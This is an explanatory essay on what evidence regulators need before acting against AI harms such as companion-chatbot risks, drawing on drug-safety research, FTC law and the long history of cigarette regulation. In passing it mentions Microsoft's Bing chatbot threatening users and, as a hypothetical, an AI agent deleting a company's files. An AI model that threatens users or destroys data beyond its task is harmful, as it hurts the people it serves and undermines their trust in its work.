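# How regulators act on AI harms when only incident reports and anecdotes exist

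## What regulators can do before the evidence is in

Before a government restricts a consumer product such as a drug or a car part, someone has usually estimated how often it harms people and compared that with what happens to people who do not use it. Such studies take years, but a product can start causing harm on its first day of sale. Until the studies are done, officials have to work with incident reports (accounts of one event in which a product harmed someone or could have), lawsuits, press stories and staged tests. Many governments are in this position with artificial intelligence at the same time, because chatbots became widely used before researchers had much evidence on the effects of long use.

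Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. In June 2026 he told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that policy debates about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, center mainly on anecdotal reports and high-profile incidents. By then, plaintiffs across the country had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies, and more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions. Ferguson wanted to move more slowly. He said he did not want "to learn about the market through enforcement" before he had the company data the FTC was collecting for a study due in 2027.

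An official who has only incident reports and anecdotes can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is action against a product that later proves not to cause the suspected harm. A missed harm is a failure to act, or late action, on a product that does cause it. Waiting for better evidence makes false alarms rarer and missed harms more common. But how much damage a mistake does depends heavily on what the official does. A mistaken public warning causes some embarrassment and some lost sales, while a mistaken ban takes a useful product away from everyone who used it safely. How good the evidence needs to be therefore depends on the action it is supposed to justify.

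### What each kind of evidence can show

A single incident report, if accurate, establishes that an event happened and that the product was somehow involved. Reports about chatbots can be unusually detailed because the conversation often survives word for word, but a transcript shows only what was written, not what the user would have done without the chatbot. Claiming that the product caused a death means claiming that, without it, the person would not have died, or not when they did. Anecdotal evidence, meaning single cases or small collections of them, lacks the comparison group needed to test that claim.

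A cluster of similar reports is stronger evidence than a single report. It makes a freak event or a fabrication less likely, and recurring details, such as the same age group or product feature, can point to a mechanism. But a cluster does not give a rate, which also requires a denominator, such as the number of users, miles or conversations. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) notes that reporting systems for medicines record the number of suspected reactions but not the number of people who took the drug.

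Incident counts are also unreliable because they depend on who bothers to report. In 1982, British regulators faced a surge of reports about benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug. Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, put the total at 3,500, including 61 deaths, and added that growing publicity had undoubtedly hastened the reporting. Regulators cannot tell from a rising count alone whether harm is increasing or the problem is getting more attention.

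Even a good denominator is of little use without a base rate, which is how often the harm would occur in the same people without the product. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. Then about 10,000 users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect, and some of them will have used it shortly before. Two hundred lawsuits would be no surprise. If the chatbot raises the risk by a tenth, it causes 1,000 additional deaths a year, yet the individual case files might look the same. Both a stack of tragic cases and the lack of a visible surge are therefore weak evidence about whether the chatbot causes deaths.

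A staged test can prove that a product is capable of a given output under given conditions. A tester might pose as a thirteen-year-old, type a set of messages and record the replies, and other people can repeat the exercise. But the tester chooses the conditions, often to provoke the failure, so the share of bad replies in the test doesn't show how often ordinary users get them.

Surveys come closer than incident reports to supplying a denominator, because they can estimate how many teenagers use companion chatbots and how many of those users report feeling worse. But the associations they find don't establish cause. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, lonely people may seek out chatbots, or a bereavement may have led to both. Surveying more people does not show which explanation is right.

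Showing that a product causes a harm, and is not merely associated with it, normally requires a controlled study, which compares people who used the product with similar people who did not. In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses the product, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. However, trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users will most likely record no injuries. Researchers usually turn instead to a case-control study, in which they compare people who suffered the harm with similar people who did not, and check which group had used the product more. A case-control study of chatbots would need usage records, which the companies hold.

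### When anecdotes are enough

Drug-safety researchers have checked whether old anecdotes proved correct. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) searched the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 52 first reports of suspected reactions. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotes, many about a single patient. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, then searched textbooks, databases and the department's files for evidence about the suspected reactions from the next 18 years.

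Of the 47 reports, 35 were clearly correct, about three in four. That figure overstates the reliability of anecdotes in general, because 28 of the 35 contained evidence that made them convincing on the day they appeared. Some patients reacted immediately, or at the spot where the drug went in. Some reacted again when they received the drug a second time, which doctors call rechallenge. Sometimes the known pharmacology of the drug predicted the effect. In one report, five patients developed a rare kidney disorder after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic; the disorder and the exposure were both so unusual that coincidence was hardly credible. The other 19 reports had no such feature, and later work verified seven of them, or 37 per cent.

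Those 19 reports most resemble a file of chatbot incidents. Venning wrote that, at worst, about two-thirds of such reports are mistaken, and that this "cannot represent a logical basis for any regulatory action."

The qualifier "at worst" is needed because the twelve reports were unverified rather than refuted. Seven concerned blood disorders, often so rare that a real effect might not have shown up again. Another concerned hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill. More anecdotes of hair loss came in later, but Venning did not count them as confirmation because hair loss is common anyway and nobody had done the epidemiology. The best example of a slow success also involved the pill. A 1963 report linked it to heart attacks, but researchers took seven years to verify the link, and general acceptance took 13.

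Researchers often don't follow up on reports of suspected harm. Loke and colleagues looked for follow-up studies of 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had extracted from reporting databases and published between 2017 and 2021. They found no study that confirmed any of the reactions, and one that found no association. In their earlier work on 63 published case reports, 52 had received no detailed evaluation almost six years after publication. A regulator who responds to a cluster of AI incidents by waiting for research is therefore relying on work that may never be done, especially since AI has far less money and practice at this kind of follow-up than medicine has.

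The discovery of harms tends to start with anecdotes. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983) examined 18 drug reactions that turned out to be important and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV* (Venning, 1983) found that when formal studies later confirmed the suspicion, they were case-control studies or similar work that began with the disease, not studies that followed users of the drug forward in time.

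Some anecdotes can show that a product caused an injury without further confirmation. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds. The drug may be found in the lesion, as when a kidney stone consists almost wholly of triamterene, a diuretic. The injury may occur exactly where the drug went, like a mouth ulcer from aspirin held against the gum. A physical test on the patient may reproduce the reaction, or an infection may be traced to the organism that contaminated the batch. In each case, the evidence links the product to the injury in that person, so a comparison group would add little about cause. Aronson and Hauben still want further studies to quantify the risk, because proof that a product can injure people does not show how often it does.

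*When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) makes a related argument that some treatment effects are too large to need a trial. The same logic applies to harms. In one of the paper's examples, a child has a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes loose within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there for 720 ten-second periods. Counting half an event for those periods, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440.

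Glasziou and colleagues suggest that ratios above 10 very probably reflect real effects, provided that the probability of so large a difference arising by chance is below 0.01. Ratios of about 2 are less reliable. Non-randomised evidence on hormone replacement therapy showed effects of roughly that size and seriously misled doctors. Individual cases are also easily misleading when a condition comes and goes by itself, as depression does, rather than staying stable, like a lodged bead.

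Some AI harms meet these tests much more easily than others. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) deletes a company's files, the logs can link the product to the damage, much as finding a drug in a kidney stone links the drug to the stone. A teenager's worsening depression after months with a companion chatbot is close to the hardest case. Depression fluctuates and is common among teenagers, the exposure is gradual, and no one could ethically re-expose the teenager to see whether the depression worsens again. Transcripts help, especially when the user followed instructions the chatbot wrote, but they are better evidence of what the chatbot said than of the effect it had.

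### The range of actions, from a warning to a ban

Regulators have many options between doing nothing and taking a product off the market. The table lists the common ones roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Action | What it does | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Warns the public officially; binds nobody | Needless worry, and less trust in the next warning |
| Information demand | Orders companies to answer questions or hand over records | Staff time and legal fees |
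| Reporting duty | Makes companies report incidents as they occur | Continuing paperwork |
| Warning label | Makes companies tell users about a suspected risk | Some people avoid a harmless product |
| Design duty | Requires or forbids a feature | Engineering costs, and a worse product for some users |
| Age limit | Shuts out users below a set age | Young people lose whatever good the product did them |
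| Suspension | Stops sale or use, sometimes before an investigation ends | Every user loses the product, and the company may not recover |

Reporting duties and warning labels are process rules, which impose duties to test, record, report or disclose without restricting the product itself. Design duties and age limits are substantive rules, which change what a product may do or who may use it. Process rules are attractive when evidence is thin because some of them produce the missing evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, favours reporting systems for adverse events partly for this reason. It also points out that agencies could often use their existing powers to deal with the risks that emerge.

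Information demands serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. The FTC subpoenaed the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The weakness of such measures is that a company can answer every question and file every report on time while its product continues to hurt people.

Regulators sometimes go straight to their strongest measures on the basis of reports. In August 1982, the British committee on drug safety advised the government to suspend the licence for benoxaprofen, and the manufacturer later surrendered it. Most of the 3,500 reports, as Teeling Smith noted, concerned a sensitivity to sunlight that doctors already knew about, but the 61 deaths weighed more. Venning records a smaller case, in which two patients suffered liver damage on phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant with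 five chemical relatives that doctors had already linked to the same injury. The drug left the market for that reason, so no one could later verify that it had caused the damage. A ban can end the research along with the harm, so a false alarm of this kind may never be discovered.

### What the law requires first

An agency's legal powers determine how far up the table it may go. The FTC can proceed against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, but a 1994 statute limits what it may call unfair. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) explains that the agency may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress was reacting to the agency's use of its unfairness power in the 1970s against what it saw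 as violations of public policy, which an FTC official later described as misuse.

"Likely to" means that the FTC need not wait for injuries to occur. In the 1980 policy statement that first set out the three-part test, the FTC ruled out "trivial or merely speculative harms" but accepted unwarranted health and safety risks. It added that a small harm to many people, or a significant risk of concrete harm, can be substantial enough. Emotional harm does not ordinarily qualify, which makes the test harder to apply to companion chatbots, where distress and emotional dependence are among the suspected injuries.

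International Harvester, a tractor case reported in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984), shows how the test applies to a small number of incidents. The fuel tank sat so close to the engine that petrol could boil, and opening the cap on a hot tractor could send a geyser of fuel into the farmer's face. Harvester had known about the geysering since 1955 but did not warn customers effectively until 1980. The record contained more than 90 incidents, in which eleven people were burned and one died. But Harvester had built about 1.3 million of these tractors over more than 40 years, so there was about one known injury or death for every 108,000 tractors.

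The FTC held that Harvester's silence was not deceptive, because a product with so small a risk is still reasonably fit for use. But it held that the silence was unfair. The injuries were grave, many farmers could not guard against a danger they had never heard of, and the silence brought the public no benefit that could offset the burns. A tiny accident rate did not prevent a finding of unfairness when the missing safeguard was only a warning. One dissenter objected to the reliance on accident rates. The majority answered that after 40 years of experience the accident rate is the best measure of risk, and that without such experience the agency would use the best indirect evidence available. New AI products lack that experience, so under this reasoning a regulator would use indirect evidence.

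The same test can also defeat a case. In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. It reversed that decision a year later, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The original complaint had described users who generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners replied that it never alleged that anyone had published a false one, identified no likely injury, and dismissed the tool's legitimate uses "without any empirical or even qualitative evidence." Politics also influenced the reversal, since the White House had told the agency to look for orders that burden AI innovation, and the previous majority had found the same facts sufficient under the three conditions, which leave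 room for such disagreement.

When injury is hard to prove, deception may be easier to establish. The FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that affects their choices, but it need not show actual injury, as it explained in the tractor case. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for children could lose such a case because of its own transcripts, without any study of children's mental health. Ferguson told MLex that he intends to keep to established doctrines like this one, and that the companies' data will help the agency judge whether their claims are false.

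Apart from free-speech limits on laws about what a product may display, general rules are also subject to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs federal courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency must consider the relevant evidence and give a reason that connects the facts with the rule. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), after regulators had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequate explanation, so careless deregulation can fail the test too. But in FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project (2021), the Court upheld a change to media-ownership rules that rested on sparse data, and said that the Act does not generally require agencies to commission empirical research.

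How much uncertainty an agency may accept depends mostly on the wording of its statute. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), manufacturers argued that the agency had no case for restricting lead in petrol, because no single study proved that lead from car exhausts was making people ill. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument by five votes to four, reasoning that a danger exists before anyone is injured. The EPA could not act on a hunch, but it could draw conclusions from a body of suggestive and incomplete studies, and could accept a lower probability of harm where the harm would be more serious.

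Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that because scientists knew of no safe dose of a carcinogen, exposure should go as low as industry could manage. The leading opinion in the Benzene case (1980) required OSHA to show first that exposure at the existing level more likely than not posed a significant risk. On the opinion's rough scale, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well take seriously a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes. OSHA did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had to give some indication of the size of the risk.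 It then did a risk assessment and imposed the same limit in 1987.

Neither ruling governs chatbots, since each interprets a single statute, but they show legislators that a statute's wording can determine what evidence a regulator needs. If the law refers to danger, incident reports might be enough when combined with a plausible mechanism and some preliminary research. The same reports would probably not be enough if the law requires a significant risk, because they don't establish how often the harm occurs.

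European Union law is closer to Ethyl, because its precautionary principle lets authorities restrict a product while scientists are still unsure whether, or how badly, it harms people. The EU's Court of First Instance set limits on this power in Pfizer Animal Health v Council (case T-13/99), a 2002 judgment. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster, out of concern that resistant bacteria would pass to humans. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued and lost. The court held that authorities need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent, but that they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, based on conjecture without scientific support. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and a collection of press stories would not qualify. They do not have to follow the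 assessment's conclusion. The EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk to public health from virginiamycin, but the court upheld the ban because the EU institutions had given scientific reasons for departing from that advice.

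## Cigarettes: from the first studies in 1950 to federal regulation in 2009

The history of cigarette regulation shows how slowly a government can act even when the evidence is far better than incident reports. Researchers published the first large studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. The US government's expert committee concluded in 1964 that smoking caused the disease, but Congress did not give an agency broad power over the product itself until 2009. Scientific doubt explains part of the 14 years before the committee's finding and very little of the 45 years after it.

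### The studies of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) thought better diagnosis could explain only part of the rise. The two main possible causes left were tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads and coal fires. In the United States, the research began with an anecdote. According to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*, a medical student named Ernest Wynder saw the autopsy of a man with lung cancer and later heard from the widow that her husband had smoked two packs a day. Wynder started interviewing patients in 1948 and recruited Evarts Graham, a well-known surgeon and heavy smoker who doubted that the study was needed.

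Both teams ran case-control studies. In London, 20 hospitals told Doll and Hill about their lung cancer patients, and four hospital social workers questioned the patients about their smoking. For each lung cancer patient, they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, normally in the same hospital. This produced 709 pairs. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer.

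The odds that a man with lung cancer was a smoker were therefore 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. For the other men they were 622 to 27, or 23 to 1. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times more likely smokers are to get the disease than non-smokers. An odds ratio of 14 is above the ratio of 10 at which Glasziou and colleagues would start to trust non-randomised evidence about a treatment. In the United States, Wynder and Graham found that 51.2 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for 20 years, against 19.1 per cent of other hospital patients of similar age.

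A weakness of the London study was that the interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had also questioned 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers were inflating the answers, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers too, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without the disease.

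Doll and Hill then considered other explanations for the link. The cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking came first. They could think of no common cause that would make people take up cigarettes and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important factor, though some of their results were puzzling. Patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not, and Doll and Hill wondered whether the actual cause might be arsenic from insecticides sprayed on tobacco.

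Most doctors were unimpressed, and Thun points out that most of them smoked. Case-control studies were also unfamiliar, and they depend on sick people's memories. So in 1951 Doll and Hill began a cohort study, which records people's habits and then tracks who dies. They wrote to Britain's doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Two-thirds replied, including 34,439 men. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that by 1954 the early results had confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers.

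The study went on for 50 years. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports that each year lung cancer killed 16.9 of every 100,000 lifelong non-smokers, 249 of every 100,000 cigarette smokers, and 415 of every 100,000 men who smoked at least 25 a day. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking died about ten years earlier than those who never started. In the 1980s researchers still greatly underestimated the total damage, because nobody had yet followed a population that had smoked heavily from youth to old age.

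### The industry's demand for more proof

In 1953 Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that many mice developed cancer after having tobacco tar painted on their skin. The American tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, called their customers' health their first responsibility, and promised to pay for research, setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do so. The US Surgeon General (1964), the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, described the committee as a grant programme advised by nine scientists who kept their posts at other institutions.

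The committee paid for real research, but much of it had little bearing on whether cigarettes killed people. In United States v. Philip Morris (2006), a federal court found that the companies had used such bodies in a decades-long scheme to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies did not need to win the scientific argument, because research always leaves some questions open, and a company can point to one of them when it asks the government to wait.

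Some of the industry's own studies were also poor. The American Tobacco Company studied its workers, who smoked heavily, and found no excess deaths. But it had compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*).

Some of the doubt was legitimate. R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a paid adviser to the tobacco industry, suggested that certain genes might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. A similar objection can be raised to any observational study. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered it in 1959 with simple arithmetic. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers but smoking is harmless, the hidden trait that explains the difference must be at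 least nine times as common among smokers. Even if the trait caused every case, the ratio of the two groups' risks would only equal the ratio of how common the trait was in each. Nobody had found such a gene. Cornfield and his colleagues added that a doctrine of refusing to assess what was already known until the last piece of evidence arrived "would be a novel one for science".

Asking for more proof was reasonable in 1950, when Doll and Hill themselves called their report preliminary. It was much harder to defend by 1957, when a study group convened by two federal institutes and two medical charities had reviewed 16 studies from five countries and found a causal relationship. Yet in 1965 a cancer doctor still told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this testimony and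 argues that some calls for evidence about AI use the same tactic.

### How the 1964 committee got from association to cause

Surgeon General Leroy Burney said in 1957 that the evidence increasingly pointed to heavy smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and he repeated the warning more firmly in 1959. Both statements were only advisory. In June 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission. His officials hesitated, and in 1962 Burney's successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten scientists to review the evidence again, a step activists saw as another delay.

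Terry let health organisations, federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the industry, each strike any name from a list of about 150 candidates for the committee without giving a reason. He also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. This took time, but it made the committee's report hard to dismiss as the work of campaigners. The committee considered more than 7,000 articles, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market.

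The committee's main evidence was seven cohort studies covering 1,123,000 men. For each cause of death, the committee calculated how many cigarette smokers would have died at non-smokers' rates, adjusted for age, and divided the actual number of deaths by this expected number. Lung cancer killed 1,833 smokers, compared with an expected 170, a mortality ratio of 10.8. The ratio was 6.1 for bronchitis and emphysema, 1.7 for coronary artery disease, and 1.68 for all causes.

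The committee stated plainly that no statistical method can prove that an association is causal. That was a matter of judgment, and it named five criteria to guide it:

- Consistency: do different studies find the same thing? Of 29 case-control studies of lung cancer, 28 found proportionately more smokers among the patients.
- Strength: how large is the association? A ratio of 10.8 is hard to explain away, for the reason Cornfield gave.
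- Specificity: does the exposure go with one disease in particular? This was the weakest point, since smokers died more often of many diseases, but the committee argued that lung cancer stood out.
- Timing: does the exposure come first? Smokers usually began decades before they fell ill.
- Coherence: does the explanation fit everything else that is known? Death rates rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, lung cancer had increased after cigarettes became popular, and pathologists found abnormal cells in smokers' airways.

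Tar produced tumours on the skin of mice, but attempts to produce lung cancer by applying smoke or tar to animals' lungs had mostly failed. The committee still concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

A year later Austin Bradford Hill, who had worked on the 1950 study, published *The Environment and Disease*, which contains the list that epidemiologists still use. Five of the list's nine items are the committee's. Two more, a biological gradient (a larger dose does more harm) and plausibility, are points the committee had included under coherence. The other two are experiment, meaning the harm declines when someone removes the exposure, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not intend the list as a checklist, and a real cause can fail any item except timing.

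Hill also thought that the evidence required should depend on the action. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little is lost if the suspicion proves wrong. Fair evidence might justify removing a probable carcinogen from a workplace. But Hill, one of the scientists who had done most to show that cigarettes kill, wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, fats or sugar they enjoyed.

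The 1964 committee required strong evidence in practice, too. Parascandola and colleagues pooled the case-control studies it had used and found odds ratios of 5.43 for lung cancer and 4.52 for cancer of the larynx, both of which the committee attributed to smoking in men. The ratios were 2.38 for cancer of the oesophagus and 2.28 for cancer of the bladder, and the committee did not find causation for either. It mentioned timing and specificity only for lung cancer, and seems to have based its decisions on strength and coherence. Scientists now accept that smoking causes all four cancers, but the Surgeon General's reports did not say so about the oesophagus until 1982, and had still not said so about the bladder by then.

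Heart disease was a bigger omission. Among cigarette smokers in the seven studies, 11,177 died from coronary artery disease, compared with 6,431 expected at non-smokers' rates. The excess of 4,746 deaths was nearly three times the excess from lung cancer, because heart disease is so common that even a modest increase in risk kills many people. Yet the committee considered it unclear whether smoking caused the excess. A standard based on large risk ratios works well for rare diseases with one dominant cause, but it can miss most of the deaths when a product makes a common condition somewhat more common.

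### Warnings, exemptions and a lost case

In June 1964, five months after the Surgeon General's report, the FTC issued a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to say that smoking is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Its legal ground was that selling cigarettes without such a warning was unfair and deceptive.

The rule never took effect. In 1965 Congress replaced it with a law that required a milder warning, and only on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The act also barred the FTC and the states from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until mid-1969, any in advertisements. The companies faced one weak national rule instead of a strong federal one and possibly many state ones. The warning appeared in 1966, 16 years after the first studies, and later became the model for proposals to put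 warning labels on social media.

From 1967, the Federal Communications Commission required stations that carried cigarette advertisements to also air anti-smoking messages. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, which also ended the stations' duty to air the opposing messages. The same law strengthened the warning on packs and stopped states from imposing their own health-based rules on cigarette advertising. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1992), the Supreme Court held that the law also blocked some lawsuits by smokers who said that later advertisements should have warned them more clearly, so the mandatory label partly protected cigarette companies from liability.

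When Congress created a regulator for consumer products in 1972, it excluded tobacco. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it, and issued rules to keep them from minors. The Supreme Court struck the rules down by five votes to four in FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000). The majority accepted that tobacco was a grave threat to public health, but more evidence of harm would have weakened the FDA's legal position. The FDA's statute allows only products that are safe for their intended use, so an FDA with authority over cigarettes would have had to ban them, and Congress had passed several laws that assumed they would stay on sale.

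*Policy Coherence in US Tobacco Control* (Yang and Novotny, 2009) still called tobacco the country's leading preventable cause of death in May 2009. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act the next month, 45 years after the government's experts had settled whether smoking caused disease. The Act finally let the FDA regulate what was in a cigarette. The agency could set product standards, review new products before sale and demand the companies' research on health effects, but it could not ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero.

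### What the delay cost

Americans smoked more in the decade after the first studies appeared. Consumption rose from 3,322 cigarettes per person aged 15 and over in 1950 to 3,986 in 1961, according to the Surgeon General's figures. Smoking then fell, from 43 per cent of adults in 1965 to 18 per cent about half a century later (Hall and Doran, 2016, *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?*).

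Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the decline had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012. They used national surveys to reconstruct when people born in each year started and stopped smoking, and combined this with death rates for smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked. They first compared actual deaths with those expected if everyone had died at the never-smokers' rates, and estimated that smoking had caused 17.7 million deaths over the period. They then repeated the calculation assuming that efforts against smoking had never begun and people had kept starting and quitting much as they had before 1964, which added the 8 million deaths.

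The University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* reports that the people saved gained an average of 19.6 years of life. Tobacco control prevented 11 per cent of expected deaths in the first decade and 48 per cent between 2004 and 2012. The benefits came slowly because many people who died in the 1960s had already smoked for decades.

The estimate of 8 million depends on the imaginary country, which nobody can observe. Some smokers would surely have quit after reading about the research even if officials had done nothing, and in that case the estimate overstates the effect of tobacco control. The 17.7 million deaths also don't measure the deaths caused by delay, since no law would have stopped all smoking in 1964. To estimate those, researchers would have to rerun the model with the same measures starting earlier, say in 1957. The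 number would probably be large, because the decades in which the measures saved the most lives would have come sooner.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Proof was easier for cigarettes in several ways, most importantly because the effect was so large. Suppose heavy users of a companion chatbot have twice the rate of depression of light users. By Cornfield's arithmetic, a hidden trait that explained the whole difference would need to be only twice as common among the heavy users, as loneliness could easily be. Researchers would have to measure and rule out many such traits, whereas smoking researchers, who found a ratio of 10, had few plausible candidates to consider.

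Cigarettes also stayed much the same. Filters spread during the 1950s, but the cigarettes on sale in 1954, when the first results came out, were close to those the doctors were smoking when they described their habits in 1951. A chatbot may go through several models in three years, and a company can change the chatbot's behaviour overnight. Smoking is easy to measure in cigarettes per day, and lung cancer appears on death certificates, but dependence on a chatbot has no comparable unit. Because cigarettes offered little beyond pleasure and relief from craving, a mistaken restriction would have harmed smokers less than losing a chatbot would harm people who use it for work, study or medical questions. By Hill's reasoning, regulators would therefore need stronger evidence to ban a chatbot, though not to issue a warning about one.

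In other respects AI should be easier to study. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, while some of the harms attributed to chatbots appear within months. Doll and Hill had to send interviewers to hospitals to ask patients what they remembered smoking. Researchers studying AI could use a company's logs instead of interviews, if the company cooperates.

The tobacco companies did not cooperate. In 1963 Terry's committee invited every major manufacturer to submit relevant information. Brown & Williamson had nicotine research from its parent company but withheld it, although its general counsel wrote that July that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The 1964 report classified smoking as a habit and not an addiction. The Surgeon General did not formally reverse that judgment for 24 years, until 1988, partly because he had no power to demand the company's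 research and had to wait for outside science.

Nobody has shown that AI companies are hiding anything on that scale, but they do decide what outsiders learn. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause, as Casper and colleagues complain. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had no settled norms for disclosing its safety testing or the effects of its products after release. If a company already has the data that would settle a question, a regulator may be able to subpoena that data instead of waiting for independent studies.

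## Social media and teenagers in the United States: health advisories, research and courts

The US Surgeon General's *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, issued by Vivek Murthy in May 2023, concluded that there was not enough evidence to call social media "sufficiently safe" for children and adolescents. Murthy based his warning on this gap in the evidence because he had no finding comparable to the 1964 conclusion by an earlier Surgeon General's committee that smoking causes lung cancer. Regulators usually ask whether a product has been shown to do harm, but Murthy wanted protections in place until someone showed that social media was safe.

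### The advisories of 2023 and 2026

Murthy called this a safety-first approach and argued that the United States already applies it elsewhere. Toy makers must have an outside laboratory test their toys, carmakers must run crash tests, and drug companies must demonstrate that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. But Congress required those tests by law, and it has passed no similar law for social media. Those tests are also much easier to run. A laboratory can check a toy for lead in a day, while a safety test of Instagram would have to track the moods of very different teenagers for years. Nobody has proved by that standard that television or competitive sport is sufficiently safe either, so officials cannot decide what to restrict based on a lack of proof alone.

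Murthy had some evidence of harm. The advisory cites a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health, after adjustment for their mental health at the start. In a survey, 46 per cent of teenagers said social media made them feel worse about their bodies, and 14 per cent said better. But the advisory also reports that 58 per cent of adolescents said social media helped them feel more accepted, and 67 per cent said it gave them people who could support them through tough times. Murthy asked policymakers to strengthen and enforce minimum ages, limit features that maximise time spent, and make companies share health data with independent researchers.

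On 20 May 2026 the same office issued the *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use*, which covers all screens, including video games, gambling apps and AI chatbots. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, signed the opening letter and invoked the precautionary principle, stating that "action cannot wait until all evidence is available." The advisory acknowledges that most of the evidence is observational and that studies have found positive, negative, mixed and no effects. It was written without a formal systematic review, and a few of the papers it cites were still unpublished.

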